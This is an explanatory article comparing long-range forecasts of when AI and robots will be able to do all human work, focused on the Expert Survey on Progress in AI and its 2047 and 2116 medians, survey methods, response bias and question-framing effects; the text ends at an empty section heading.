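# Long-range forecasts of when machines will take over human work, compared with surveys of AI researchers

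## What these forecasts predict and how to read them

Long-range forecasts of machine labour estimate when artificial intelligence (AI) and robots will be able to do the work that people now do for pay. They come from AI researchers, economists, company heads and experienced forecasters. Some rest on one person's argument and others on polls of thousands of researchers, and the longest cover four centuries. The forecasts differ partly because forecasters disagree about the future, and partly because they have different events in mind or sum up similar beliefs with different numbers. Anyone comparing a single forecast with a survey of AI researchers first has to account for the differences in events and summary numbers.

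### From one task to every job

The narrowest forecasts predict when a machine will be able to do a single task. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked researchers about 39 tasks, including folding laundry and wiring a new house. They called a task feasible once one of the best-funded laboratories could build a system for it in under a year if it chose to. Broader forecasts cover a whole occupation, such as surgeon or truck driver, which involves many tasks. The broadest cover all tasks or all occupations. Some forecasters leave out physical work, so they don't have to predict progress in robotics. In ordinary speech, however, "taking over" means that employers use the machines and people no longer hold the jobs.

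The survey behind that paper is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts has run several times since 2016 among researchers who publish at leading AI venues. It uses two milestones for the automation of all human work. The first, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), is reached when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The second, full automation of labor (FAOL), is reached when every occupation is fully automatable, meaning that unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than people. For both milestones, respondents were asked to ignore anything in which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury.

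These conditions are strict. They must hold for every task, so one exception is enough to rule out HLMI. A robot plumber that is as good as a human but costs twice as much does not meet them, and neither does a system whose work a person has to check and correct.

The milestones are lenient, however, in requiring only feasibility (that a machine could do the work) and not adoption (that machines are in fact doing it). Both ESPAI definitions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, divides the path into three stages: a capability first exists, then organisations put it to use, then society measurably changes. The gaps between stages vary widely. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades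 after factories first adopted electricity, whereas ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. The RAND team therefore point out that a computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

Sarma and colleagues describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but the question respondents read covered only capability. If respondents took the question as written, a late date for FAOL is a forecast of slow technical progress and doesn't indicate how quickly they expect firms to buy the machines.

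The name of a milestone doesn't reliably show how much a machine must do to reach it. Luke Muehlhauser, who studied AI forecasts in 2016 for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, started from an older and looser sense of HLMI: a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. He then showed how many details this definition leaves open, including the share of occupations, the skill of the person the machine is compared with, the time allowed for training and the cost. He suggested that someone interested in the job market might choose 70% of occupations at human cost, while someone worried about losing control of AI might choose a few occupations, such as AI research and computer security, and ignore cost. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) also uses the abbreviation HLMI, but for a lower bar than ESPAI's. Many recent forecasts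 concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with no settled meaning. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026), which reports on a recurring survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), gives one precise definition.

| Milestone | How much work | Human rival | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, Grace and colleagues | Every task | Human workers | Below human cost |
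| FAOL, Grace and colleagues | Every occupation | Human workers | Below human cost |
| HLMI, Zhang and colleagues | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks | Median person paid for the task in 2019 | None in the definition |
| HLMI, Muehlhauser | 95% of occupations, after at most six months' training | Median-skilled paid worker | 10,000 times human cost |
| AGI, Forecasting Research Institute | At least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Professional at the 90th percentile | Five times human cost |

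These definitions can't be ranked on a single scale of difficulty. The LEAP definition compares machines with the strongest human performers in the table, but it excludes physical work, allows machines to fall short on a tenth of the tasks and allows them to cost five times as much as a person. A forecaster could therefore give it an earlier date than HLMI without contradiction.

A late date for the last occupation does not imply late dates for the rest. Muehlhauser expected that by the time machines reach human level at the last occupation on any such list, they will be far better than people at many or most of the others.

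### Reading a probability curve

Few serious forecasters claim to know the year. What they have is a probability for every year, and the usual way to draw it is as a rising curve. Years run along the bottom, and the height of the curve at each year is the chance that the event has happened by then. The curve can flatten but never fall, because an event that has happened stays happened. Here is an invented forecast for HLMI:

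| By the end of | Chance that HLMI has arrived | Added since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 10% | – |
| 2040 | 32% | 22 points |
| 2050 | 50% | 18 points |
| 2060 | 62% | 12 points |
| 2080 | 77% | 15 points |
| 2120 | 90% | 13 points |

In the table, the probability reaches 10% in 2030, 50% in 2050 and 90% in 2120. The 50% year is the median, the figure usually quoted in headlines. You can also start from a year and look up its probability, which is 32% for 2040. Survey designers use both directions. In a fixed-probabilities question, they give a probability and respondents supply the year. In a fixed-years question, they give a year and respondents supply the probability.

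This forecaster thinks HLMI is about as likely to arrive by the end of 2050 as to arrive later or never. She gives the year 2050 itself a chance of perhaps only 1.5%, and she gives a date after 2080 nearly one chance in four. If HLMI has not arrived by the end of 2050, her forecast has not failed, because she gave that outcome even odds. Arrival in 2029 would not refute her forecast either, though it would count against her compared with someone who had given it 60%.

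Her most likely decade is the 2030s, well before her median. This is normal for a curve with a long tail to the right, as real forecasts often have. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* reproduces the curve that Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, held in early 2026 for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It peaked in 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His 10% year was 2027, his median was 2030, and his 90% year was some time after 2050.

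Confusing a forecast's peak, its most likely year, with its median leads to false news reports. In the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's group complained that several newspapers had compared its old most likely year with later figures of a different kind, and had implied that it was once confident about 2027. Kokotajlo's forecast did lengthen, but the change should be measured between medians, which moved from 2028 in April 2025 to the end of 2030 in January 2026.

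A median also doesn't show how sure the forecaster is. Suppose a second person gives 10% by 2045, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2060. Both forecasts have a median of 2050, but only the first person has a strong reason to prepare for 2035. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) therefore recommends reporting two points on the curve, such as the years when the probability reaches 20% and 80%, instead of the median alone.

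Each ESPAI respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, then averaged the curves at each year to get the aggregate forecast. This average need not match anyone's opinion. If one respondent is certain that HLMI will arrive by 2040 and two are certain that it won't arrive before 2100, the aggregate for 2050 is 33%, even though the first respondent would say 100% and the other two would say 0%.

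### Forecasts with an "if" in them

Some curves cover only part of the future. A conditional forecast gives the chance of an event on the assumption that something else is true, and the assumption that causes most trouble is that the event happens at all. "If machines ever reach this level, when?" is a reasonable question, but whoever answers it sets aside every future in which they never do. An unconditional forecast keeps those futures in. To get from one to the other, multiply:

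chance by a given year = chance that it ever happens × chance by that year, if it happens

Someone who gives a 60% chance that HLMI will ever exist, and a median year of 2050 if it does, is giving a 30% unconditional chance that it will exist by 2050 (0.6 × 0.5). The unconditional chance reaches 50% only when the conditional chance reaches about 83% (0.6 × 0.83 ≈ 0.5), which may be many decades later. If the person gives only a 40% chance that HLMI will ever exist, there is no unconditional median year, because the unconditional chance never reaches 50%.

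The LEAP question on AGI has this two-part form. Panellists first gave the chance that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and then the year they expected this to happen, if it does. The median expert answers were 80% and 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's heading for the result gives 2050 as the median forecast and omits the condition. Multiplying 80% by the 50% chance that agreement comes by 2050, if it comes before 2100, gives an overall chance of about 40% by 2050. The overall chance reaches 50% in roughly 2057, assuming a straight line between the conditional 50% year, 2050, and the conditional 75% year, 2065. This conversion is rough because the two medians may come from different people, but it is closer than treating 2050 as the unconditional median.

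ESPAI's curves don't need this correction, because when respondents wrote that a probability would never be reached, Grace and colleagues entered 100 million years and kept the answer in the average.

The HLMI question does carry a different condition, however, because respondents were to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Its forecasts therefore exclude wars, collapses and similar events. The FAOL question did not include that assumption. Forecasts by close observers of the AI industry often exclude a deliberate slowdown in the same way. Converting such a forecast into an unconditional one requires the chance of the disruption and the curve that would apply if it happened, which forecasters seldom publish. Readers can still tell the direction of the correction. If there is a 20% chance of a disruption that would end progress for good, every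 probability on the curve falls by a fifth and the median year moves later.

### Where the dates come from

The simplest method is judgement, in which someone who knows the field weighs whatever seems relevant and names a date. Forecasters who extrapolate progress estimate how much of the distance to human ability a field has covered in a known number of years, and assume the same pace for the rest. Those who work from computing power estimate how much computation the human brain performs and when that much will become affordable. Others multiply steps: they list everything that has to happen, estimate the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the probabilities. Forecasters who use measured trends score AI systems on work tasks over several years and extend the trend. Pollsters ask many people the same question and combine their answers.

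Agreement between two methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because one may have influenced the other. Muehlhauser noticed that simple extrapolations of computing power gave results close to expert opinion, but he suspected that the experts had known about those extrapolations for years and had relied on them. Disagreement is also hard to trace, because in his experience almost no forecaster explained their reasoning in enough detail for a critic to find the number in dispute.

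Informed people looking at the same technology give forecasts that range from a few years to four hundred, and that spread needs explaining. In November 2026 Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, wrote that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed the work. They meant roughly the point at which a company would choose automated researchers alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI. The aggregate forecasts of AI researchers surveyed in 2023 reach even odds in 2047 for machines doing every task and in 2116 for every occupation, and the economist Robin Hanson has estimated two to four centuries. Part of the gap comes from definitions, since the 2027 date concerns one occupation in a world without a slowdown. But the 2047 and 2116 dates come from a single survey and from two milestones that look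 nearly identical. Sarma and colleagues also report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, still disagree widely about timing.

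## The survey of AI authors, 2016 to 2024

The median years of 2047 and 2116 come from the 2023 wave of ESPAI. Katja Grace, who leads the survey for AI Impacts, has run it four times: in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In October 2025 she wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods that the 2024 results were "coming soon", but none had appeared by early 2026, when Sarma and colleagues still counted the 2023 wave as the latest large survey of experts. Individual forecasts are therefore compared with answers that researchers gave in October 2023, less than a year after the launch of ChatGPT.

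### How AI Impacts runs it

ESPAI's organisers invite people who published in the previous year at leading venues, which in AI are mostly conferences. In 2022 they invited a random half of the authors at two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, because another survey team had the other half of the addresses. For 2023 they invited all the authors they could reach at six venues: those two, a third machine learning conference (ICLR), two broader AI conferences (AAAI and IJCAI) and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*.

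The six venues yielded about 21,800 names. Grace and colleagues found email addresses for 20,066 of these people, and 18,459 of the addresses worked. They received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%, and 95% of those who started the survey finished it. The 2022 wave had 738 responses, a rate of 17%.

The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, so it gave people with strong opinions about the dangers of AI no special reason to accept or refuse. Recipients could still have inferred that the survey covered risk, because the emails included some of the organisers' names and linked to earlier waves.

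The organisers also paid respondents. They first tried the survey on two groups, each 5% of the list, and offered $50 to one group and nothing to the other. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the organisers extended the offer to everyone, including the unpaid group. The median respondent took about 16 minutes, so the pay came to nearly $190 an hour. Everyone on the list also received an announcement beforehand and several reminders.

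Each respondent sees a random selection of the questions, which lets the survey include more of them without getting longer. In 2023, 1,714 people gave usable answers on HLMI and 774 on FAOL. According to AI Impacts, an average question was answered by 96% of the people who saw it, and the most-skipped one by 90%, so some critics were wrong to take small numbers like these as a sign that most respondents had skipped the awkward questions. Because the selection is random, the 774 are a fair sample of all respondents. The FAOL estimate is less precise than the HLMI one, but the random selection doesn't bias it.

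For questions about timing, half the respondents get the fixed-probabilities version throughout, with chances of 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half get the fixed-years version, with periods of 10, 20 and 50 years. For HLMI the last period is 40 years because of a slip in an earlier wave, which the organisers kept so that the waves would stay comparable. The two versions lead to noticeably different dates, and the published figures combine them.

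Grace and colleagues fit a standard smooth curve, called a gamma distribution, to each person's answers. The curve starts at zero on the day of the survey and rises towards 100%, and two adjustable numbers determine how quickly it rises.

Grace and colleagues clean the data before fitting the curves. In 2023 they discarded 555 answers in which the probability fell over time, which is impossible. They also repaired answers from people who had typed a calendar year, such as 2033, instead of a number of years. Such choices affect the results slightly. For example, older articles give the 2022 median year for HLMI as 2059, the figure first reported, but later changes to the code and cleaning moved it to 2060.

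### What three waves of respondents predicted

| Wave | HLMI, 10% year | HLMI, median year | FAOL, 10% year | FAOL, median year | Answers on HLMI and FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | about 2136 | 259 and 97 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 | 461 and 202 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 | 1,714 and 774 |

The 2016 counts are from before the data were cleaned. Grace and colleagues give that year's FAOL median as 2136 in one place and 2138 in another, a difference too small to matter with only 97 answers.

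The median year for HLMI barely changed from 2016 to 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in the fourteen months between the second and third waves. The median for FAOL moved nearly three decades later in the first period and nearly five decades earlier in the second.

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the expected wait for both HLMI and FAOL shrank by roughly a third. The aggregate forecast for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, which cut the wait, counted from the year of each survey, from 38 years to 24. The forecast for FAOL moved 48 years earlier, which cut the wait from 142 years to 93. Shifts in the forecasts for individual tasks are also easier to interpret as a proportion of the wait, because respondents expected most of the tasks within about a decade. Across the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, the median year moved earlier by only one year on average, and for 11 of the tasks it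 moved later.

The shifts in the HLMI and FAOL forecasts are unlikely to be due to chance differences in who answered. Grace and colleagues tested this among respondents who got the fixed-probabilities version. After trimming extreme answers, they found that the average 50% year for HLMI had moved about 12 years earlier, with a confidence interval of 8 to 17 years. For FAOL it had moved about 38 years earlier, but the size of that shift is very uncertain, with an interval of 13 to 62 years.

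The change of venues can't explain the shift either. Grace and colleagues found that the median years given by respondents from the two original conferences and the four added venues differed by about three months for HLMI and six years for FAOL. Researchers in the same population had changed their minds, after a year in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out and governments began to discuss regulating AI.

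Between the 2016 and 2023 surveys, the median year for HLMI in the aggregate forecast moved 14 years earlier, but the 10% year moved two years later, from 2025 to 2027. This is partly because time had passed. The 10% year was nine years away in 2016 and only four years away in 2023. The year 2025 has since passed without HLMI, as a forecaster who gave it a 10% chance should have expected.

Before the FAOL question, respondents gave dates for four occupations: truck driver, retail salesperson, surgeon and AI researcher. In the trimmed comparison, the date for truck driver did not change between 2022 and 2023. The date moved earlier by three or four years for retail salesperson, about six years for surgeon and 22 years for AI researcher.

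Even so, respondents expected their own occupation to be the last of the four to become automatable. They also had to name an existing occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. The most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77 and healthcare practitioners with 56. Lifland and colleagues, by contrast, forecast superhuman AI researchers as early as 2027. The AI authors may know better than anyone how hard their work is to automate, or they may overrate the difficulty, as people in other trades do. The survey can't separate these explanations. Anyone who expects AI research to be automated first, and to speed up everything after it, disagrees with these respondents about the order of events as well as the dates.

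### How far respondents disagree

AI Impacts noted in its summary of the 2023 survey that individuals "disagreed a lot", and it plotted a sample of individual forecasts as thin lines behind the average. Some respondents were nearly certain that HLMI would arrive within a couple of decades, while others gave it little chance of arriving this century.

The shaded band around the average in the published charts is a 95% confidence interval for the average opinion of the researchers whom the survey represents. It is narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because nearly four times as many people answered the HLMI question. Grace and colleagues point out that respondents had not moved closer together. Even a survey of a million people, which could estimate the average opinion almost exactly, could leave the arrival of HLMI as uncertain as before.

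Many researchers seem unaware of how much their forecasts differ. Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist, and 44% answered "not much", 46% "a moderate amount" and only 10% "a lot".

Seniority doesn't appear to explain the spread, since neither time in the field nor number of citations had a significant effect on HLMI dates. But the team checked this on only about 200 people, split into four groups of about 50, so only a large difference would have stood out.

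In all three waves, people who took their undergraduate degree in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than people who took theirs in North America. In 2023 the Asian group put it 11 years earlier than respondents from Europe, North America and all other regions combined. The groups were large, with 624 people educated in Asia, 499 in Europe and 414 in North America. Nobody has established the cause, but the gap evidently persists among people who work in the same field and publish at the same conferences. Because of this gap, the aggregate forecast depends somewhat on the mix of nationalities at those conferences.

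### Older surveys, for comparison

AI researchers had answered questions of this kind before 2016. The earlier surveys do not reflect anything that happened after 2018, but they show whether the ESPAI dates were typical of their time.

The best known of these surveys is Müller and Bostrom (2016), *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. In 2012 and 2013 they wrote to 549 people in four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in conferences on artificial general intelligence, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited authors in the field. They received 170 replies. They used the older, looser definition of HLMI that Muehlhauser started from, which covers only most professions. The median respondent gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by some time between 2040 and 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075.

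In 2017 the computer scientist Toby Walsh surveyed about 300 specialists in AI and robotics and more than 500 people outside the field, using much the same definition of the milestone as Müller and Bostrom. He published the results in 2018 as *Expert and Non-expert Opinion About Technological Unemployment*. The specialists' median year for a 50% chance of reaching the milestone was in the 2060s. The non-specialists expected it about two decades sooner.

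Ross Gruetzemacher, David Paradice and Kang Bok Lee surveyed people attending three AI conferences in the summer of 2018 and published the results in 2020 as *Forecasting extreme labor displacement*. They asked what share of paid human tasks AI could feasibly perform, whereas the other surveys asked about a single milestone. The median answer was 22% in 2018, 40% in five years and 60% in ten. Respondents gave even odds of AI reaching 90% of tasks within 25 years, or by about 2043, and 99% within 50 years, or by about 2068.

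Judging by the last two figures, the final few tasks may lag far behind the rest. These respondents expected the step from 90% to 99% to take as long as the 25 years before it.

Before 2022, surveys of mainstream AI authors tended to give dates around 2060, even though some asked about a much less demanding milestone than ESPAI did. Müller and Bostrom's earlier date is probably due partly to their sample. People who travel to a conference on artificial general intelligence are likely to think it achievable, and the attendees surveyed gave an earlier date than the most-cited authors did. The choice of whom to invite seems to affect the forecast at least as much as the wording of the milestone. For a survey like ESPAI, the equivalent concern is which of the invited researchers choose to respond.

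### The people who did not answer

The 2023 invitation reached many researchers who did not respond, 85% of the total, and the answers alone can't show what they think. If most of them deleted the email because they regarded HLMI as a fantasy, the true median for the field could be decades later than 2047, and the 2,778 responses would be the same. Any case for trusting the result therefore has to rest on indirect evidence, and Grace and her co-authors have gathered a fair amount.

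The 15% response rate is respectable for a survey of this kind. An analysis of 199 online surveys found a median rate of 26%, with rates nearer 10% for surveys that went to more than 20,000 people. According to AI Impacts, a similar survey of AI researchers published in 2025 had a response rate of 4%. These comparisons don't show that the people who responded resemble those who didn't, since a survey with an ordinary response rate can still be biased.

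Evidence about when people dropped out is more useful. If sceptics avoided the topic, many would open the survey, see what it was about and leave. In 2023, 3,270 people opened it, and 492 (15%) left without answering anything. Almost everyone who answered one question finished the survey. The organisers also varied the logos on the 2022 invitation. The logos they tried included those of the University of Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about AI. The response rate hardly changed, but Grace calls this an informal test because other parts of the invitation varied at the same time.

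For the 2023 survey, the team also looked up public information on 369 people who responded and 589 who did not. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Women were 66% as common, though they made up about a tenth of either group. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations responded at 69% of the overall rate, and people in Asia at 84%.

Most of these characteristics had no significant connection with HLMI dates, so under-representation on them should have little effect on the aggregate date. The exception is education in Asia. Respondents who studied there expect HLMI sooner, so a representative sample would give a slightly earlier date than 2047. About 39% of the respondents with a known region studied in Asia, and at equal response rates the share would have been about 46%. Since the Asian-educated group's date is 11 years earlier, a rough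 calculation suggests that the extra seven points would move the aggregate by less than a year.

The shortage of industry researchers deserves more attention than its effect in the data suggests. Many of the most capable systems come from companies, and researchers at companies that keep their work secret may not publish at any of the six venues, in which case they are not on the list of 21,800 names. A higher response rate wouldn't add them, and comparing respondents with non-respondents can't detect their absence. If people who see unreleased systems expect earlier dates than those who don't, ESPAI's forecasts will tend to be too late. The opposite is possible too, because people whose careers depend on rapid progress may overestimate it.

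The survey may also attract enthusiasts and worriers, who would both tend to expect HLMI soon. To check, the organisers asked respondents how much thought they had previously given to when HLMI would be developed. Only 7.6% chose "a great deal", the option for those with a particular interest in the subject. When asked the same about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, 10.3% chose it.

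Even if all of the 7.6% with a special interest in the question had been certain that HLMI would arrive by 2047, removing them would lower the aggregate chance for that year only from 50% to about 46% and move the median later by a few years. The real effect must be smaller, because people with a special interest don't all hold that view. This group therefore can't have produced the 2047 result.

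Milder interest is harder to rule out as a source of bias. The top answer set a high bar, and the next one down, "a lot", meant that the respondent had thought enough to have their own views. Grace and colleagues report that 1,113 respondents chose one of these two answers on the social-impacts question, while 621 chose one of the bottom two. In the first group, 71% gave more than a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome from HLMI, compared with 34% in the second. If people with some interest in the subject were more willing to take the 16-minute survey, it would over-represent their opinions.

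AI Impacts has a good reply to this for its most controversial result, the median 5% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad. The median was still 5% among respondents who had thought little or very little about the subject. The FAQ concentrates on extinction because most of the criticism has been about that. It has no similar check for the HLMI and FAOL dates, so readers who want to use ESPAI for timing have to rely on the more general evidence.

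Grace thinks people who work on AI safety probably take part more often than others, and she knows of a few researchers who refuse on principle. In the 2024 wave, the organisers gave non-respondents a link where they could explain why they hadn't taken part. Only twelve people used it. Two of them said that one of their reasons was to prevent effects they expected such research to have, such as support for slowing AI down. Twelve answers from a list of tens of thousands are too few to show how much opinion affects who takes part, but they confirm that it affects some refusals. Grace suggests that the organisers of a future wave could pay a subset of people far more than $50 and see whether the extra respondents answer differently. That would be a much better test than any she has run so far.

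### Experts in AI, amateurs in forecasting

Even if the sample were perfect, AI authors' beliefs could still be poor guides to the future. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI research with no particular training in forecasting, and they cite earlier work in which specialists forecast poorly within their own subjects. They also note that respondents' dates are so far apart that most of them must be very inaccurate, and that changes of wording that should make no difference shift the answers by decades.

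Only 7.6% of respondents had made a special interest of when HLMI would arrive. This helps defend the survey against the charge of bias, but it also weakens the case for trusting the forecasts, because the other respondents had no special interest in the question and produced their curves during a fifteen-minute questionnaire. An AI researcher spends their working life on a narrow problem, such as making a certain kind of model train faster. That gives them some sense of what is hard, but no practice in judging how long it will take machines to perform surgery or run a shop, let alone do every job at a lower cost than people.

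Grace and colleagues offer two defences. The first is that a crowd can be more accurate than its members, because one person's overestimate cancels another's underestimate. This works when people make their mistakes independently. AI authors read the same papers, attend the same conferences and see the same products, so they are likely to share some errors, which averaging does not remove. Between 2022 and 2023, for example, thousands of researchers lived through the same surprising year, and their forecasts jumped in the same direction. Either that year revealed an extraordinary amount about the next century, or the 2022 answers were less well considered than their precise-looking medians made them seem, or both.

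The second defence is that nothing clearly better is available. In the FAQ, AI Impacts argues that every policy on AI already rests on a guess about the future, usually an unwritten one, and that many fairly well-informed guesses are often preferable to the unstated guess of whoever is in charge. It also treats the figures as rough estimates and advises readers to respond by analysing the questions more carefully, not by acting on the exact numbers. The defence succeeds if the figures are used in this limited way. It supports taking HLMI within a few decades seriously as a possibility, because so many people in the field do, but it does not support a plan that would work if HLMI came in 2047 and fail if it came in 2035.

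Comparing the AI authors' forecasts with those of people who have spent more time on such questions is one way to test whether lack of forecasting experience matters. Grace and colleagues collected several of these other forecasts, mostly from around the same time. Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts and build up a record, had a median of 2039 for general AI in 2023. The forecasting group Samotsvety had 2043. Ajeya Cotra and Holden Karnofsky, two analysts who had written at length on the subject, had 2040 and 2060 respectively. The definitions vary, and some of these forecasts concern AI that transforms the economy without necessarily doing every task. Still, the HLMI median of 2047 lies within their range, so the AI authors were fairly close to more practised forecasters at that time. The FAOL median of 2116 is more than fifty years later than the latest of these forecasts.

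In the roughly two years to 2025, the Metaculus median fell from 2039 to 2031. Until a later wave of the survey is out, it will be unclear whether AI authors' forecasts have moved as far since October 2023.

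## Why the same researchers say both 2047 and 2116

In the 2023 survey, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that can do every task and 2116 for machines that can do every occupation. Different respondents answered the two questions, so no one necessarily holds both views. But AI Impacts chose the groups at random, so they should have similar beliefs, and both are too large for chance to explain a 69-year gap. The gap also appeared in earlier surveys, at about 75 years in 2016 and 104 in 2022. It must come from the questions or from how people read them.

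### Two questions about nearly the same event

The table sets out the two questions, using the wording in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

| | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone | "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" | Whatever the occupation, "machines could be built to carry out the task" at a higher standard and a lower cost than people |
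| What to ignore | Work where being human is itself an advantage | The same |
| Feasibility or adoption | Feasibility | Feasibility |
| Assumption about the world | No major negative disruption to science | None |
| Lead-in about jobs | None | Four named occupations, then one the respondent expects to be among the last automated |

An occupation is either one large task or a bundle of smaller ones, and the FAOL definition itself refers to an occupation's work as "the task". Machines that can do every task can therefore do every occupation. HLMI is if anything the harder milestone, since it also covers tasks that are nobody's job. So HLMI should arrive no earlier than FAOL, yet respondents in every wave have put it more than 60 years earlier.

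One objection is that a job involves more than its tasks, such as deciding which of them to do and answering for the result. In the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *Katja Grace on the Largest Survey of AI Researchers*, Grace said that some of her colleagues think of occupations this way, but that she still would not expect combining the tasks to take another 50 years once machines could do all of them.

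The contradiction already appears with single occupations. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the median answers before any curve-fitting:

| 2016 question | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10 | 75% |
| Retail salesperson | 13.5 | 60% |
| Surgeon | 30 | 20% |
| AI researcher | 50 | 1% |
| Occupation among the last to be automated | 100 | 0% |
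| FAOL | 90 | 0.01% |
| HLMI | 40 | 10% |

AI research is one of the tasks HLMI covers, but respondents expected machines to master every task ten years before they could replace an AI researcher. The same thing happened in 2023, when the aggregate forecasts for surgeon and AI researcher were both later than the one for HLMI.

### Testing the explanations

Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap. They list several possible causes, and other survey answers make some more plausible than others.

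The lead-in to the FAOL question is the strongest candidate explanation for the gap. Before answering it, respondents estimate when four occupations could be automated, then name another that they expect to be among the last and estimate a date for it too. To be consistent, they can't give a date for FAOL earlier than the one they gave for that occupation. Respondents who get the HLMI question don't have to think of a hardest case. Grace suggested in the interview that "all tasks" makes people think of things like cleaning a floor or writing an essay, while "occupations" makes them think of something large and complicated.

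The 2016 answers fit this account. The median wait was 100 years for the last occupation and 90 for FAOL, so respondents were treating the two as roughly the same question. The two dates also moved by similar amounts between 2022 and 2023. Among people who supplied years for given probabilities, the trimmed average moved about 32 years earlier for the last occupation and about 38 for FAOL. But the lead-in can't fully explain the gap, because respondents estimated when the AI researcher's job would be automated before they had to name a last occupation, and that date was already later than the one for HLMI.

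Even if the lead-in is responsible for the gap, 2116 isn't necessarily the mistaken date. Both definitions say "every" or "all", so a careful answer to either requires thinking about the hardest case, which the lead-in at least made the FAOL group do.

Only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues undisrupted, so FAOL dates could be later because respondents expect a war or a collapse. By about 2050, the aggregate chance is a little over 50% for HLMI and 20% for FAOL. For the assumption alone to explain this difference, respondents would have to be very pessimistic, giving roughly a 60% chance to a disruption that prevents full automation by then (1 − 0.2 ÷ 0.5).

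Their answers about retail work suggest that they did not expect progress to break down before 2050. The question about retail salespeople is in the same block as FAOL and also lacks the assumption. According to Adamczewski, the median respondent asked about given years put the chance of automating that job at 50% by 2043 and 90% by 2073. Respondents who thought a breakdown before 2050 was likely would not have expected so much progress in the following decades.

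Another possibility is that "occupation" suggests physical work and "task" does not. When AI Impacts tested the questions on people who thought aloud as they answered, some misread the questions this way. Yet AI research involves little physical work, and respondents still expected its automation to come later than HLMI. They also didn't put physical tasks especially far off when asked about them directly. They gave even odds of a machine wiring a new house within 17 years, compared with 19 years for writing a high-quality machine learning paper. The five kinds of job they most often named as among the last to be automated were management, the arts, computing, science and healthcare, with construction and repair absent. Management and healthcare involve responsibility for other people, so "occupation" may bring to mind work with people more than manual work.

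Finally, some respondents may have answered the FAOL question as if it were about adoption, despite the instruction. Grace recalled seeing this in testing too. For this to explain the whole gap, respondents would have to expect employers to keep hiring people for about seventy years after better and cheaper machines became possible. It could still explain part of the gap, but the data don't show how many respondents read the question this way.

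The survey can't measure how much each of these causes contributes, because everyone who answered the FAOL question had first gone through the occupations, and everyone who answered the HLMI question had read the assumption about science. Separating the causes would take three more randomly assigned groups, one given the FAOL question on its own, one given the HLMI question after the occupations, and one given the HLMI question without the assumption. For now, the most likely explanation is that thinking about whole jobs, especially the hardest one, makes people expect a much longer wait.

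### Asking for a year or for a probability

A smaller change of wording, which leaves the event the same, also has a large effect. In 2023, 875 people answered the fixed-probabilities version of the HLMI question, which asks for years, and their combined curve reached 50% after 17 years, in 2040. Another 837 answered the fixed-years version, which asks for probabilities, and their combined curve reached 50% after 34 years, in 2057. The published date of 2047 comes from pooling the two groups.

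Grace (2017), in *Some survey results!*, reported the same effect in the first wave. The median respondent asked by what year HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving gave a date 40 years away, while the median respondent asked how likely it was to arrive within 40 years said 30%. The effect also appeared in most of the questions on tasks and occupations, and in earlier trials on members of the public.

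Nobody has established why the answers differ. One plausible reason is that asking for the year when the chance reaches 90% implies that such a year will come, while someone asked for the chance by a given year can answer 0%. Grace and colleagues do not know which version of the question gets more accurate answers, so they give the two equal weight.

The effect doesn't explain the gap between HLMI and FAOL, because both questions came in both versions, but it does make a framing explanation for that gap more believable. If switching from years to probabilities can double the forecast wait for a single milestone, switching from tasks to occupations with a long lead-in could plausibly have a larger effect. The shift between survey waves is better supported than either date, since even the later of the two 2023 figures is earlier than the combined forecast from 2022.

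### From three answers to one curve

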